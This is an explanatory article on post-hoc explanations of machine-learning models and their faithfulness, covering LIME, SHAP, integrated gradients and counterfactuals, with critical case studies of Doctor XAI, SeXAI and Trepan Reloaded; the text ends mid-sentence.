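# Post-hoc explanations of machine-learning models and their faithfulness

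## What post-hoc explanations are and what it means for one to be faithful

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. It takes an input, such as a loan application or a chest X-ray, and returns an output, such as a credit score or a diagnosis. Some models, such as a decision tree with four questions or a formula that adds up six weighted numbers, are small enough that a reader can see exactly how they produce each output. A deep neural network can have millions of parameters, and an engineer can inspect all of them and still not know why it labelled a particular X-ray "pneumonia". Researchers call such a model a black box. They also use the term for a simple model that its owner keeps secret.

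A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black-box model's output that a separate procedure produces after training. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021), which reviews more than fifty earlier surveys, distinguishes local explanations from global ones. A local explanation concerns one output for one input, such as why the model turned down a particular applicant, while a global explanation concerns the model as a whole. Most of the widely used methods are local. Researchers were visualizing neural networks' decision surfaces by 1992, but the subject became more urgent when the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply in May 2018 and raised the question of whether people have a right to an explanation.

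The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for replacing black-box models with models that are readable by design, on the ground that these give more faithful explanations than anything added afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, report her argument but caution that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" still has to be checked. Their example is attention, the weights that many language models place on each word of a text while processing it. Some researchers took these weights for a built-in explanation, until others cast doubt on whether the weights reflected what drove the output. Models that are readable by design also become harder to read as they grow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a linear formula does not help anyone if hundreds of its features matter.

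### How the main methods work

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper, relies on a surrogate model: a simple model that imitates the black box and that people read in its place. LIME's surrogate only has to be right in the neighbourhood of one input. Suppose a classifier has labelled a newsgroup post "atheism". LIME describes the post as a list of words, each present or absent, and makes a large number of copies with random words deleted. (A deliberate change of this kind, made to see how the output responds, is a perturbation.) It runs the black box on every copy and gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original. Then it looks for the linear formula $g$ that makes

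$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

as small as possible while using no more than a set number of words. Here $f$ is the black box, $z$ is one of the copies, $z'$ is that copy's list of present and absent words, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight, which shrinks as $z$ gets further from the original post $x$. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. For photographs, patches of similar pixels take the place of words, and greying out a patch takes the place of deletion.

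Ribeiro and colleagues concede that this can fail. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can express the reason. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no good linear approximation of it. They thought LIME was fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

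LIME's coefficients are a feature attribution, meaning an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, also yields a feature attribution, but it takes the numbers from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had worked out in 1953 how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP the players are features. Start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time, and note how much the output moves when feature $i$ arrives. Repeat this for every possible order and take the average. The result is the feature's Shapley value:

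$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is simply the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Ten features already have 3,628,800 orders, so software estimates the average. Kernel SHAP, one of the estimators in the paper, does it with LIME's own regression and a different set of weights.

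Shapley values are attractive because of a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee argued that only one attribution of this additive form has three properties at once: the numbers add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a counterexample, which shows that the theorem also needs symmetry, the condition that two interchangeable features get equal numbers.

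They also raised the more practical difficulty that the theorem does not define "absent". Few models can run with a feature missing, so another value has to replace it. One option is to take the replacement from a baseline, which is a fixed reference input. An all-zeros baseline is common, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that it can produce odd results because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary (nobody has a height of zero). Another option is to average the model's output over all training records that share the values of the features present. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which this method credits a feature the model doesn't use. The model computes $y^2$ and does not use a second feature, $x$. In the data, $x=5$ appears only in a rare record where $y=5$ too, and the average output is 2.5. To explain the output of 25 for that record,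 the averaging version of SHAP gives 11.25 to each feature, since either value alone identifies the record, while the baseline version gives $x$ zero. Someone using the averaging version to audit the model for use of a forbidden feature would wrongly conclude that it uses $x$.

Gradient-based methods use the internals of a neural network to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount. For an image, colouring each pixel by its gradient produces a heat map, often called a saliency map. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the weakness of these methods with a one-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero and the feature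 receives an attribution of zero. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance between them. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

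These methods disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) works through several of them on the function $f = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ with a baseline of zero. Putting in $x_1=x_2=1$, where the output is 2, gives:

| Method | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
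| Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The disagreement is entirely about how to divide the term $x_1x_2^2$, which depends on both features and doesn't naturally belong to either. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are more closely related than the table suggests. A Shapley calculation switches each feature from its baseline to its actual value in one jump. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if the function is smooth, splitting the jump into ever smaller steps and treating each step as a separate feature turns Shapley values into integrated gradients. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) tried a similar subdivision with SHAP and a different gradual method, and intermediate step sizes gave attributions between those of the two methods. The attributions therefore depend on the step size, which the method's designer chooses.

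Some explanations use rules or trees instead of giving a number for each feature. An analyst can run the black box on many inputs, train a small decision tree to reproduce its outputs, and read the tree. For a single input, the Anchors algorithm of 2018 searches for a short list of conditions under which the black box almost always gives the same output, whatever the other features are. An example is "income below 20,000 and two missed payments, therefore refuse". *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes anchors as local, sufficient conditions. In work on text, the nearest equivalent is a rationale, the subset of words that an explanation identifies as the basis of the output.

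A counterfactual explanation is a slightly altered copy of the input for which the model gives a different output. For example, a rejected applicant might be told, "With 3,000 more in annual income, you would have got the loan." Software finds a counterfactual by searching for the smallest change that flips the result. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) notes that the changed features need not be the ones with the highest attributions.

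Concept-based explanations use concepts that people have words for, such as stripes, instead of pixels. A researcher collects photographs with and without stripes, finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates the two groups, and measures how much the score for "zebra" rises when the activations shift that way. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, mention a version that is readable by design, the concept bottleneck model. It first converts the input into named concepts and then computes the output from them.

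### One attribution, two different models

Suppose an input has two features, both equal to 1, and the baseline sets both to 0. One model computes AND, which outputs 1 only if both features are 1. Another computes OR, which outputs 1 if at least one feature is 1. Both models output 1 for this input and 0 for the baseline. Two features can be added in only two orders, so the Shapley calculation fits in a small table.

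| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Add feature 1, then feature 2 | feature 1 adds 0, feature 2 adds 1 | feature 1 adds 1, feature 2 adds 0 |
| Add feature 2, then feature 1 | feature 2 adds 0, feature 1 adds 1 | feature 2 adds 1, feature 1 adds 0 |
| Shapley values (average) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Output if one feature goes back to 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the features are "earns over 30,000" and "owns a house", the output is a loan, and an applicant has both features. Under the AND model she would lose the loan if she lost either one, while under the OR model she could sell the house and keep the loan. She can't tell which model applies to her from an explanation that assigns 0.5 to each feature.

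A different way of averaging would not fix the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi list efficiency (the numbers add up to the change in the output) and symmetry among the desirable properties. The output changes by 1 in both models, and the two features are interchangeable in each, so any method with these properties must assign one half to each feature. Gradient × input lacks efficiency, and it does distinguish the models. With AND written as $x_1x_2$ and OR as $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, it assigns 1 to each feature for AND and 0 to each for OR. These values correctly reflect the effect of changing a single feature, but they give neither feature any credit in OR, even though the output depends only on those two features.

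Each feature is necessary but not sufficient in the AND model, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR model. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, prove that a feature's Shapley value measures how much holding it fixed, in addition to a subset of the other features, adds to the probability that the output is preserved, averaged over all such subsets. This averaging loses the distinction between necessity and sufficiency. They prefer to list the smallest sets of features that suffice, which distinguishes the toy models because the list for AND contains only the pair, while the list for OR contains each feature by itself. Counterfactuals also distinguish them, since flipping the output takes one change in the AND model and two in the OR model.

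An explanation can also keep the numerical scores and add one for the pair. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, measure the interaction of two features as the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. For AND this is $1-0-0+0=+1$, and for OR it is $1-1-1+0=-1$. These extra scores make the explanation longer, since a model with 30 features has 435 pairs, and triples can interact as well. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) study saliency methods on data built from such logical gates. They question what the scores actually mean, and regard the loss of information as the general result of reducing interactions to one score per input.

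The problem also arises outside toy models. Mothilal and Tan took standard datasets on income and credit, computed attributions with LIME and SHAP, then searched for counterfactuals while allowing only certain features to change. On two of the datasets, Adult-Income and German-Credit, they found more counterfactuals by changing features outside the top three than by changing any of the top three. For a model that predicts hospital admission from over 200 features, SHAP ranked demographic features highest, LIME ranked the patient's chief complaint highest, and the counterfactual method DiCE favoured the triage data, so a doctor could form a quite different idea of the model depending on the method used.

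### Faithfulness, fidelity and plausibility

The two values of 0.5 in the loan example are correct as Shapley values. The mistake is to infer from "0.5" that if the feature were different, the outcome would be different. Watson and colleagues quote an observation from 2020 that there is no standard procedure for converting Shapley values into a statement about a model's behaviour, so developers rely on their own idea of what the numbers mean. Whether an explanation is true therefore depends partly on what people take it to assert, which makes "faithful" harder to define than it looks.

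Under the usual definition, from Jacovi and Goldberg, an explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if it convinces people. The term "reasoning process" is vague, and they admit that the field has no agreed formal version of it. They instead list assumptions that researchers tacitly make when they test for faithfulness. One is that two models give the same outputs if and only if they reason in the same way. Another is that a single model gives similar outputs on similar inputs if and only if it reasons about them similarly. A third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently, which is why it makes sense to draw a heat map. The AND and OR models both break the third assumption, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse it.

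Fidelity is a narrower, computable property. It is the share of a stated set of inputs on which a surrogate gives the same output as the black box. Subhash and colleagues found papers using one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity, and they themselves treat faithfulness and fidelity as one property. Keeping the two separate is useful because a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still misdescribe the model. In the loan example, if everyone in the bank's records who earns over 30,000 owns a house and nobody else does, a surrogate that uses only income matches the AND model on every record. Its fidelity is 100%, but it wrongly implies that owning a house is irrelevant. (It also matches the OR model perfectly.) The error would show up only on inputs the records don't contain. These inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model was trained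 on, and the model's response to them may itself be uninformative.

It is easy to produce plausible explanations that are not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems in which a second component, trained on justifications that people wrote, writes a sentence justifying the model's output. The sentences sound like good reasons because the component was trained to imitate human justifications, but nothing ties them to the computation that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a heat map over the words of a text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because silly-looking explanations would warn them off the wrong answers, yet every explanation would be false. In real use, they worry that a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will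 reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, will believe that the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction.

The newsgroup classifier in the LIME paper illustrates the opposite case, an explanation that is implausible but apparently faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation for one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The model does seem to have used them. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so a learning algorithm would be likely to rely on it. Nobody traced the computation itself, so the evidence only supports calling the explanation "apparently faithful". The explanation was valuable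 because it showed that the 94% accuracy would not carry over to posts from other sources. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024) makes the general point that when an explanation is faithful but makes no sense, the fault is in the model.

Faithfulness is best treated as a matter of degree. An explanation short enough for a person to take in leaves out parts of the computation it describes, and on some inputs those parts will matter. Jacovi and Goldberg compare a strictly faithful explanation to a unicorn and complain that researchers keep publishing counterexamples to methods that nobody should have expected to be perfect. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of the input space. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but useless for question answering.

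### Three levels of evaluation

Most of the literature sorts methods for evaluating explanations by a scheme that Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017, which Pinto and Paquette summarise. The most demanding level is application-grounded evaluation, in which the intended users do their real work with the explanations. For example, a study might check whether teachers help their pupils better when a dashboard explains its estimates. Such a study shows whether explanations are useful, but Pinto and Paquette note that it does not directly test whether they are faithful. The heat map with the punctuation marks illustrates why.

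Human-grounded evaluation also has people do tasks, but simplified ones. Researchers may show participants two explanations and ask which is better, which comes close to measuring plausibility. Or they may give participants an input and an explanation and ask them to predict the model's output (forward simulation), or to work out which change to the input would alter the output (counterfactual simulation). A model's simulatability is how well people can make such predictions on other inputs after seeing explanations. Pinto and Paquette count success at these tasks as evidence of faithfulness, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg say that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality.

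Functionally grounded evaluation needs no human participants. A program computes a property of the explanations as a proxy for what the evaluator wants to know, such as the fidelity of a surrogate, the number of features in a rule, how much an attribution changes between two nearly identical inputs, or how far the output drops when the highest-scoring features are deleted. This takes little enough computation to run on thousands of inputs. Pinto and Paquette doubt that it can support claims about faithfulness at all, and think stability, the consistency of explanations across similar inputs, is perhaps the only thing it measures well.

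## Two case studies from 2020: hospital records and food images

A surrogate's fidelity depends on the inputs researchers use to measure it, and for some kinds of data these are hard to choose. When LIME deletes random words from a newsgroup post, the result usually still resembles a post. Hospital records are harder to alter sensibly. A record lists the diagnoses from each visit as codes, which doctors choose from thousands, and many codes are variants of the same disease. Deleting one at random may leave three closely related codes in place.

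Two systems from 2020 base their explanations on an ontology, a formal hierarchy of a domain's concepts. Doctor XAI explains predictions made from hospital records, and SeXAI explains how a network classifies photographs of food. In *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023) argue that people need background knowledge to understand an explanation, and that a hierarchy lets a designer make the same explanation more general or more specific for different readers. The 2020 papers on Doctor XAI and SeXAI include no tests of the explanations on people. In *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) tested explanations from a third system, Trepan Reloaded, on people and also measured its fidelity.

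### How Doctor XAI builds an explanation

*Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) aims to explain Doctor AI, a recurrent neural network (one that processes a sequence step by step) that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit from those at past visits. The inputs are codes from ICD-9, the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which is organized as a tree. The digits before the dot stand for a general condition and the digits after it for a more specific one. For example, 276 covers disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance, and 276.4 is one particular acid-base disorder. The outputs are 272 broader groups of diagnoses, and Doctor XAI explains the ten that the network ranks highest.

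The procedure starts by finding the $k$ patients in the database whose histories most resemble the history of the patient in question. To compare two codes, it uses the Wu-Palmer similarity:

$$\text{WuP}(c_1,c_2)=\frac{2\,d(L,R)}{d(c_1,L)+d(c_2,L)+2\,d(L,R)}$$

Here $L$ is the most specific category that contains both codes, $R$ is the root of the tree, and $d$ counts the steps between two points. If $L$ lies three steps below the root and each code lies one step below $L$, the similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. If the codes share only the root, it is 0. The distance between two visits is the smallest total penalty for editing one list of codes into the other, where replacing a code adds 1 minus the similarity and adding or deleting one adds 1. An algorithm called dynamic time warping lines up the visits of two patients, even if one had more visits, and combines the distances between visits into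 a single distance between the patients. By this measure, a patient with a broken hand is closer to one with a broken wrist than to one with food poisoning. A method that only checks whether codes match would treat all three as equally different.

Next, Doctor XAI makes synthetic patients by masking codes in the neighbours' records. It picks a code at random and deletes every code that has the same digits before the dot. Panigutti and colleagues illustrate this with a patient who made four visits:

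| Visit | Recorded codes | After masking everything under 276 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276.1, 276.2 | none |
| 2 | 276.4, 530.1 | 530.1 |
| 3 | 507, 530 | 507, 530 |
| 4 | 276.2, 530.19 | 530.19 |

The record contains seven different codes, each of which can be kept or masked. This gives $2^7=128$ versions of the record, most of which do not isolate a separate condition. The codes belong to only three groups (276, 507 and 530), so masking whole groups gives $2^3=8$ versions, including the original record and an empty one.

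Panigutti and colleagues altered the neighbours rather than the patient whose prediction needed explaining because they worried that the network might give the same labels to every altered copy of a single patient. A surrogate could learn nothing from such copies. The neighbours differ from one another to begin with, so their labels vary.

The network then labels each synthetic patient. A decision tree needs each patient as a single row of numbers, so Doctor XAI flattens the visits. For each code, it adds 0.5 if the code appears in the last visit, 0.25 if it appears in the visit before that, 0.125 for the one before that, and so on. In the original record above, code 276.2 appears in visits 1 and 4 and gets $0.0625+0.5=0.5625$, while 507 appears only in visit 3 and gets 0.25. No two sets of visits give the same total, so the row preserves when each diagnosis occurred.

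Finally, Doctor XAI trains a decision tree on the labelled rows, follows the real patient down the tree, and lists the conditions along the path. In a worked example, one condition is that 584.5, the code for a form of acute kidney failure, has a value above 0.12. The patient had four visits, with weights of 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the condition means a doctor recorded the code at least once in the last three visits. The system also shows the patient's visits as a timeline and colours the codes that appear in the rule.

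Each path in this kind of tree ends in a complete list of predicted groups, so the rule for a patient with ten predicted groups gives one set of reasons for all ten. A doctor who wants to know why the network predicted heart disease in particular would not get a separate answer.

Masking codes in groups also limits what the tree can learn. In every masked version of the patient above, 276.1, 276.2 and 276.4 are either all present or all absent. Suppose the network's prediction depends only on 276.1. A tree that splits on the presence of 276.4 will still match the network on all eight versions, and the training algorithm could identify the right code only from differences between neighbours' records. A doctor reading the rule would wrongly conclude that the prediction depended on 276.4. Doctor AI takes individual codes as its input, so there's no guarantee that it treats codes alike when the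 medical ontology groups them together.

### The test on 1,000 intensive-care patients

Panigutti and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They removed everyone with only one visit, which left 7,499 patients, and trained a neural network called Doctor AI on about 70% of them. They then picked 1,000 patients at random and used three methods to explain the network's top ten predictions for each one.

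One version used the ontology both to choose the neighbours and to mask their codes. Another chose the neighbours with the ontology but then flattened their records and drew a new value for each code from a normal distribution with that code's mean and spread among the neighbours. This wrongly treats diagnoses as independent of one another. The last version chose neighbours by the overlap between their lists of codes and applied the same normal-distribution perturbation, without using the ontology.

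For each version they trained one tree on the real neighbours and one on synthetic patients, and measured the fidelity of both on synthetic patients that they had held out of training. Their measure of fidelity is an F1 score, which balances missed labels against wrongly added ones. If the tree and the network both list ten groups, it is simply the share of groups that the two lists have in common. These are the averages:

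| Version | Tree trained on | $k=10$ | $k=30$ | $k=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological neighbours and masking | real neighbours | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| | synthetic patients | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Ontological neighbours, ordinary perturbation | real neighbours | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| | synthetic patients | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| No ontology | real neighbours | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| | synthetic patients | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

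Panigutti and colleagues conclude that the ontology improves fidelity at every value of $k$. With ten neighbours, the full ontological version scores 0.89, against 0.77 without an ontology and 0.73 when the ontology is used only to choose neighbours. With fifty neighbours, its lead over the version without an ontology shrinks to 0.01. Using the ontology only to choose neighbours helped at $k=30$ but did slightly worse than no ontology at $k=10$ and $k=50$, so most of the apparent benefit must come from the masking.

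But masking changes the test as well as the training data. Panigutti and colleagues do not specify whether the three versions shared a set of test patients, but judging from the reported scores, each version probably had its own. The two versions with ontological neighbours choose the same ten real patients for each explanation, so trees trained directly on those patients should be the same in both, apart from any randomness in the training. Yet these trees scored 0.81 on test patients with masked codes and 0.70 on test patients from the ordinary perturbation, most likely because masked patients make an easier test. The easier test would account for 0.11 of the 0.16 difference between 0.89 and 0.73.

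Masked patients would be easier because a held-out patient is nearly a copy of one in the training data, perhaps made from the same neighbour. The average patient had 2.65 visits with 13 codes per visit, or about 35 entries in all. Masking one condition usually leaves most of them unchanged, whereas the ordinary perturbation redraws every code. The test on masked patients would also miss the mistake described above, where the tree picks 276.4 instead of 276.1, because masking removes those codes together in the test patients too.

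It is fairer to compare the two trees within each version, since they face the same test. At $k=10$, training on synthetic patients raised fidelity by 0.08 with the full ontology, by 0.03 with ontological neighbours only, and by 0.06 without any ontology. More training data near the patient therefore helped, but the ontology added little to the benefit. At $k=30$, the synthetic patients lowered average fidelity in two of the three versions, from 0.67 to 0.62 and from 0.69 to 0.47. Panigutti and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvement as holding for all values of $k$. They also don't explain why the fidelity of the trees trained on real ontological neighbours falls from about 0.7 to about 0.1 when $k$ goes from 30 to 50. More data does not normally make a decision tree so much worse, so a fault in the procedure seems at least possible.

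The ideal test would score all the trees on the same real patients, excluding any used in the neighbour search or the perturbation. It would also include a trivial baseline, such as a tree with no branches that always returns the ten most common labels in the neighbourhood. This baseline would also have high fidelity if the network's top ten labels hardly vary among similar patients, so readers need its score to interpret the 0.89.

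### A score that ten wrong labels can pass

A tree with high fidelity on the neighbours can still disagree with the network about the actual patient. Panigutti and colleagues check for this with a separate score called hit, defined as 1 minus the Hamming distance between the tree's and the network's lists of labels. The Hamming distance counts the labels on which the lists disagree. Since hit runs from 0 to 1, they must have divided that count by something, but they don't specify what.

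The usual choice would be the total number of labels, 272. In that case hit is a very forgiving score. The network assigns ten labels to the patient. If the tree assigns ten completely different ones, the lists disagree on 20 labels, and hit is

$$1-\frac{20}{272}\approx 0.93.$$

A tree that assigned no labels would score even higher, at $1-10/272\approx0.96$. These figures are calculated here rather than reported by Panigutti and colleagues, and confirming the divisor would require checking the code behind the scores. The published averages fit that divisor well, though. At $k=50$, the trees trained on real ontological neighbours had a hit of 0.93 even though their fidelity was only 0.12 or 0.10, or about one correct label in ten.

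Panigutti and colleagues describe hit as consistently high for every version and every $k$, but if the divisor is 272, it could hardly have been low. The ordinary-perturbation trees scored 0.98 with ontological neighbours at $k=10$, which would mean that two or three of the ten labels were wrong on average. The full ontological version scored 1.00 with synthetic training at every $k$. That is good even with a divisor of 272, because the score rounds from at least 0.995 and so allows fewer than one wrong label in ten on average. One innocent explanation might be that the patient counts as his or her own nearest neighbour, as they don't mention leaving the patient out of the search.

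How much a doctor would gain from an explanation also depends on the quality of the black box. Panigutti and colleagues measured Doctor AI's recall at 10, the share of a patient's actual next diagnoses that appeared among its top ten predictions. Doctor AI scored 0.350, while a baseline that listed the diagnoses most frequent in the patient's earlier visits scored 0.383. Doctor AI beat the baseline with longer lists, scoring 0.521 against 0.473 for twenty predictions and 0.631 against 0.491 for thirty. It also beat the baseline with ten predictions on the much larger dataset that its creators used. However, the explanations concern the top-ten list in MIMIC-III, where Doctor AI did worse than the baseline.

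They anticipate this objection, replying that good prediction was not their goal and that they use the network's outputs as the correct answers for the tree. This is right about faithfulness, because an explanation can accurately describe how a poor model works. But they also predict that doctors who understand the system will make better decisions. The quality of the model matters there, because the doctor would be reading reasons for a list slightly worse than a summary of the patient's own file. They did not test this claim about doctors' decisions on anyone in this paper, although they later ran studies with clinicians.

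### SeXAI: explaining a dish by its ingredients

Donadello and Dragoni (2020), in *SeXAI*, object that the numerical features a deep network learns from raw pixels have no names. They want explanations in terms of what they call semantic features, which are attributes that people already use to recognise things, such as containing eggs. Somebody has to decide how detailed these attributes should be. "Contains chopped bacon" could be broken down into "has a cubic shape" and "is pink", but Donadello and Dragoni think this would only burden someone who wants nutritional information.

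A comprehension axiom connects the attributes to the network's output. In logical notation it is

$$\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k}O_i(x)\;\leftrightarrow\;\bigwedge_{i=1}^{l}A_i(x),$$

where each $O_i$ is an output and each $A_i$ is an attribute. The formula means that the outputs on the left apply to $x$ if and only if $x$ has all the attributes on the right. When the network picks one dish per photograph, there is a single output on the left. For pasta with carbonara sauce, the attributes are pasta, aged cheese, eggs, cold cuts and vegetable oils. A template can turn the axiom into a sentence, so that the user learns that the system recognised carbonara because it was confident about the pasta, the cheese, the cold cuts and the eggs.

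Because the axioms use "if and only if", two dishes with the same list of food categories would count as the same dish. Donadello and Dragoni suggest that weights on the axioms could accommodate different versions of one recipe. A more serious problem for faithfulness is that the axiom is a fact about food. It would be just as true if the network recognised carbonara by the shape of the bowls in which people photograph it. The word "because" in the sentence makes a claim about the network, which needs evidence of how the network classifies images.

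Donadello and Dragoni designed the experiment to find out where in the process the ontology should come in, so it did not supply that evidence. They took 156 common dishes from HeLiS, an ontology of food and healthy living that records the food categories in more than 8,000 recipes, and downloaded photographs of each dish through Google Images. After they removed the wrong pictures by hand, the dataset, called FFoCat, contained 58,962 images, 47,108 for training and 11,854 for testing. The dishes involve 51 food categories, a few very common and many rare.

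They then trained two Inception-V3 image networks. One predicted the 51 food categories directly, with a separate output for each. The other predicted the name of the dish, and the system then looked up the dish's categories in HeLiS. Donadello and Dragoni call this lookup a post-hoc strategy, and it was the baseline they hoped to beat.

They scored both with average precision. A program ranks the predicted categories by the network's confidence and lowers the threshold for accepting a prediction one step at a time. At each step it records precision, the share of accepted categories that are correct, and recall, the share of correct categories that it has accepted. Average precision weights each precision by the gain in recall:

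$$AP=\sum_n (R_n-R_{n-1})P_n.$$

Direct prediction did better than both versions of the lookup, whether Donadello and Dragoni averaged over the food categories or pooled all the predictions. The lookup did better when it scored each category with the network's confidence in the dish than when it gave every category a score of 1.

The lookup does worse because one wrong dish name can make several categories wrong at once, whereas the direct network can be wrong about one category and right about the others. If the dish network mistakes pasta with garlic, oil and chilli for carbonara, the lookup adds eggs and cold cuts that aren't there. In another case, the dish network mistook a dish of potatoes for pumpkin, and the lookup missed the category of starchy vegetables. The lookup might have done better if it had added up the dish network's confidence in all the dishes that contain a category,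 because a network that splits its confidence between two pasta dishes can still have high total confidence in pasta. Donadello and Dragoni tried only the two simpler versions.

Donadello and Dragoni conclude that using the ontology to annotate the training data improves the system's explainability. They measured whether the listed categories match the annotations for the photograph. A list can be perfectly accurate and have no connection with how a network identified the dish. The best-performing network did not identify dishes, because Donadello and Dragoni left the dish outputs out of this comparison. Their reason was that a network trained on both tasks performs just as well on the categories and reaches more than 70% mean average precision on the dishes.

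Even the combined network would predict the categories alongside the name of the dish. Unlike in a concept bottleneck model, the name would not have to depend on the categories. The network could predict "carbonara" and "eggs" from entirely different parts of the picture.

Another difficulty is that Donadello and Dragoni assigned the food categories automatically from the name of the dish. Every picture of carbonara in the training data is therefore labelled "eggs" and "vegetable oils", whether or not any egg is visible. A network can do well on these labels by learning to recognise carbonara as a whole and producing the dish's five categories. Its "eggs" output would then be accurate on the test set but might not respond to eggs at all. A good check would be to test the network on photographs of carbonara made without eggs, or on pictures in which people had marked the ingredients.

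Donadello and Dragoni do propose a removal test that addresses the right question by investigating the network itself, but they left it for future work. For each food category, a researcher would find the neurons in the last hidden layer that are most active when the category is present, switch them off, and see whether the network gets worse at recognising the dish. If it does, the size of the loss would indicate how much the category matters. Otherwise, the category is merely correlated with the output and should be removed from the axiom or relabelled as a correlation.

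### From an axiom to a larger graph

The same two researchers, Dragoni and Donadello, later developed the axioms into an explanation graph, described in *A Knowledge-based Strategy For XAI*. The graph is a network of concepts and relations from which software can generate messages for different readers.

Their example is a digital assistant for people with a chronic nutritional disease. A patient sends in a photograph of a meal, a neural network detects the recipe, and a gradient-based explainer assigns values to the ingredients. These include cold cuts, which the patient's guidelines restrict, so the graph starts with the user, the food, the guideline and the user's violation of it. Software then adds public knowledge from HeLiS, which lists cold cuts as containing animal fats and salt, and from medical databases, which link eating too many of them to cardiovascular disease. Finally, it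 adds information from private records. If the patient has hypertension, the graph can link that to cardiovascular disease too, which gives the patient a more pressing reason to change the diet. A doctor would receive the medical details, while the patient would get a simpler and more persuasive message. Privacy rules can keep some of the information out of either one.

This message could be helpful, but very little of it concerns the model. The facts about salt and blood pressure would be the same if a different network had processed the photograph, or if the patient had typed in the name of the meal. Only the values assigned to the ingredients describe how the network reached its output, and they are as faithful as the gradient-based explainer that produced them. Dragoni and Donadello mention SHAP as another possible source of these values. Adding true statements about medicine to an attribution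 makes it more convincing without making it more faithful. Dragoni and Donadello's definition of a correct explanation does not rule this out, because it requires an explanation to reflect the conceptual meaning of the output, not the process that produced it.

### Trepan Reloaded: measuring readers as well as fidelity

Confalonieri and colleagues ran an experiment with people to test whether an ontology makes explanations easier to understand. The explanations were decision trees that imitate a whole network instead of explaining one output.

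They started from Trepan, an algorithm from the mid-1990s that builds a surrogate tree by querying the network. An ordinary tree-building algorithm runs short of data as it goes deeper, since each split divides the examples among the branches. Trepan generates new examples that satisfy all the conditions leading to a branch and has the network label them. It chooses each split by information gain, which is how much the split reduces uncertainty about the network's output. It stops when the branches are nearly pure or the tree reaches a size limit.

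Trepan Reloaded changes the choice of splits. Confalonieri and colleagues supposed that people find general concepts easier to understand than specific ones, so they made the algorithm prefer features that stand for general concepts. The information gain $IG$ of a feature $X$ becomes

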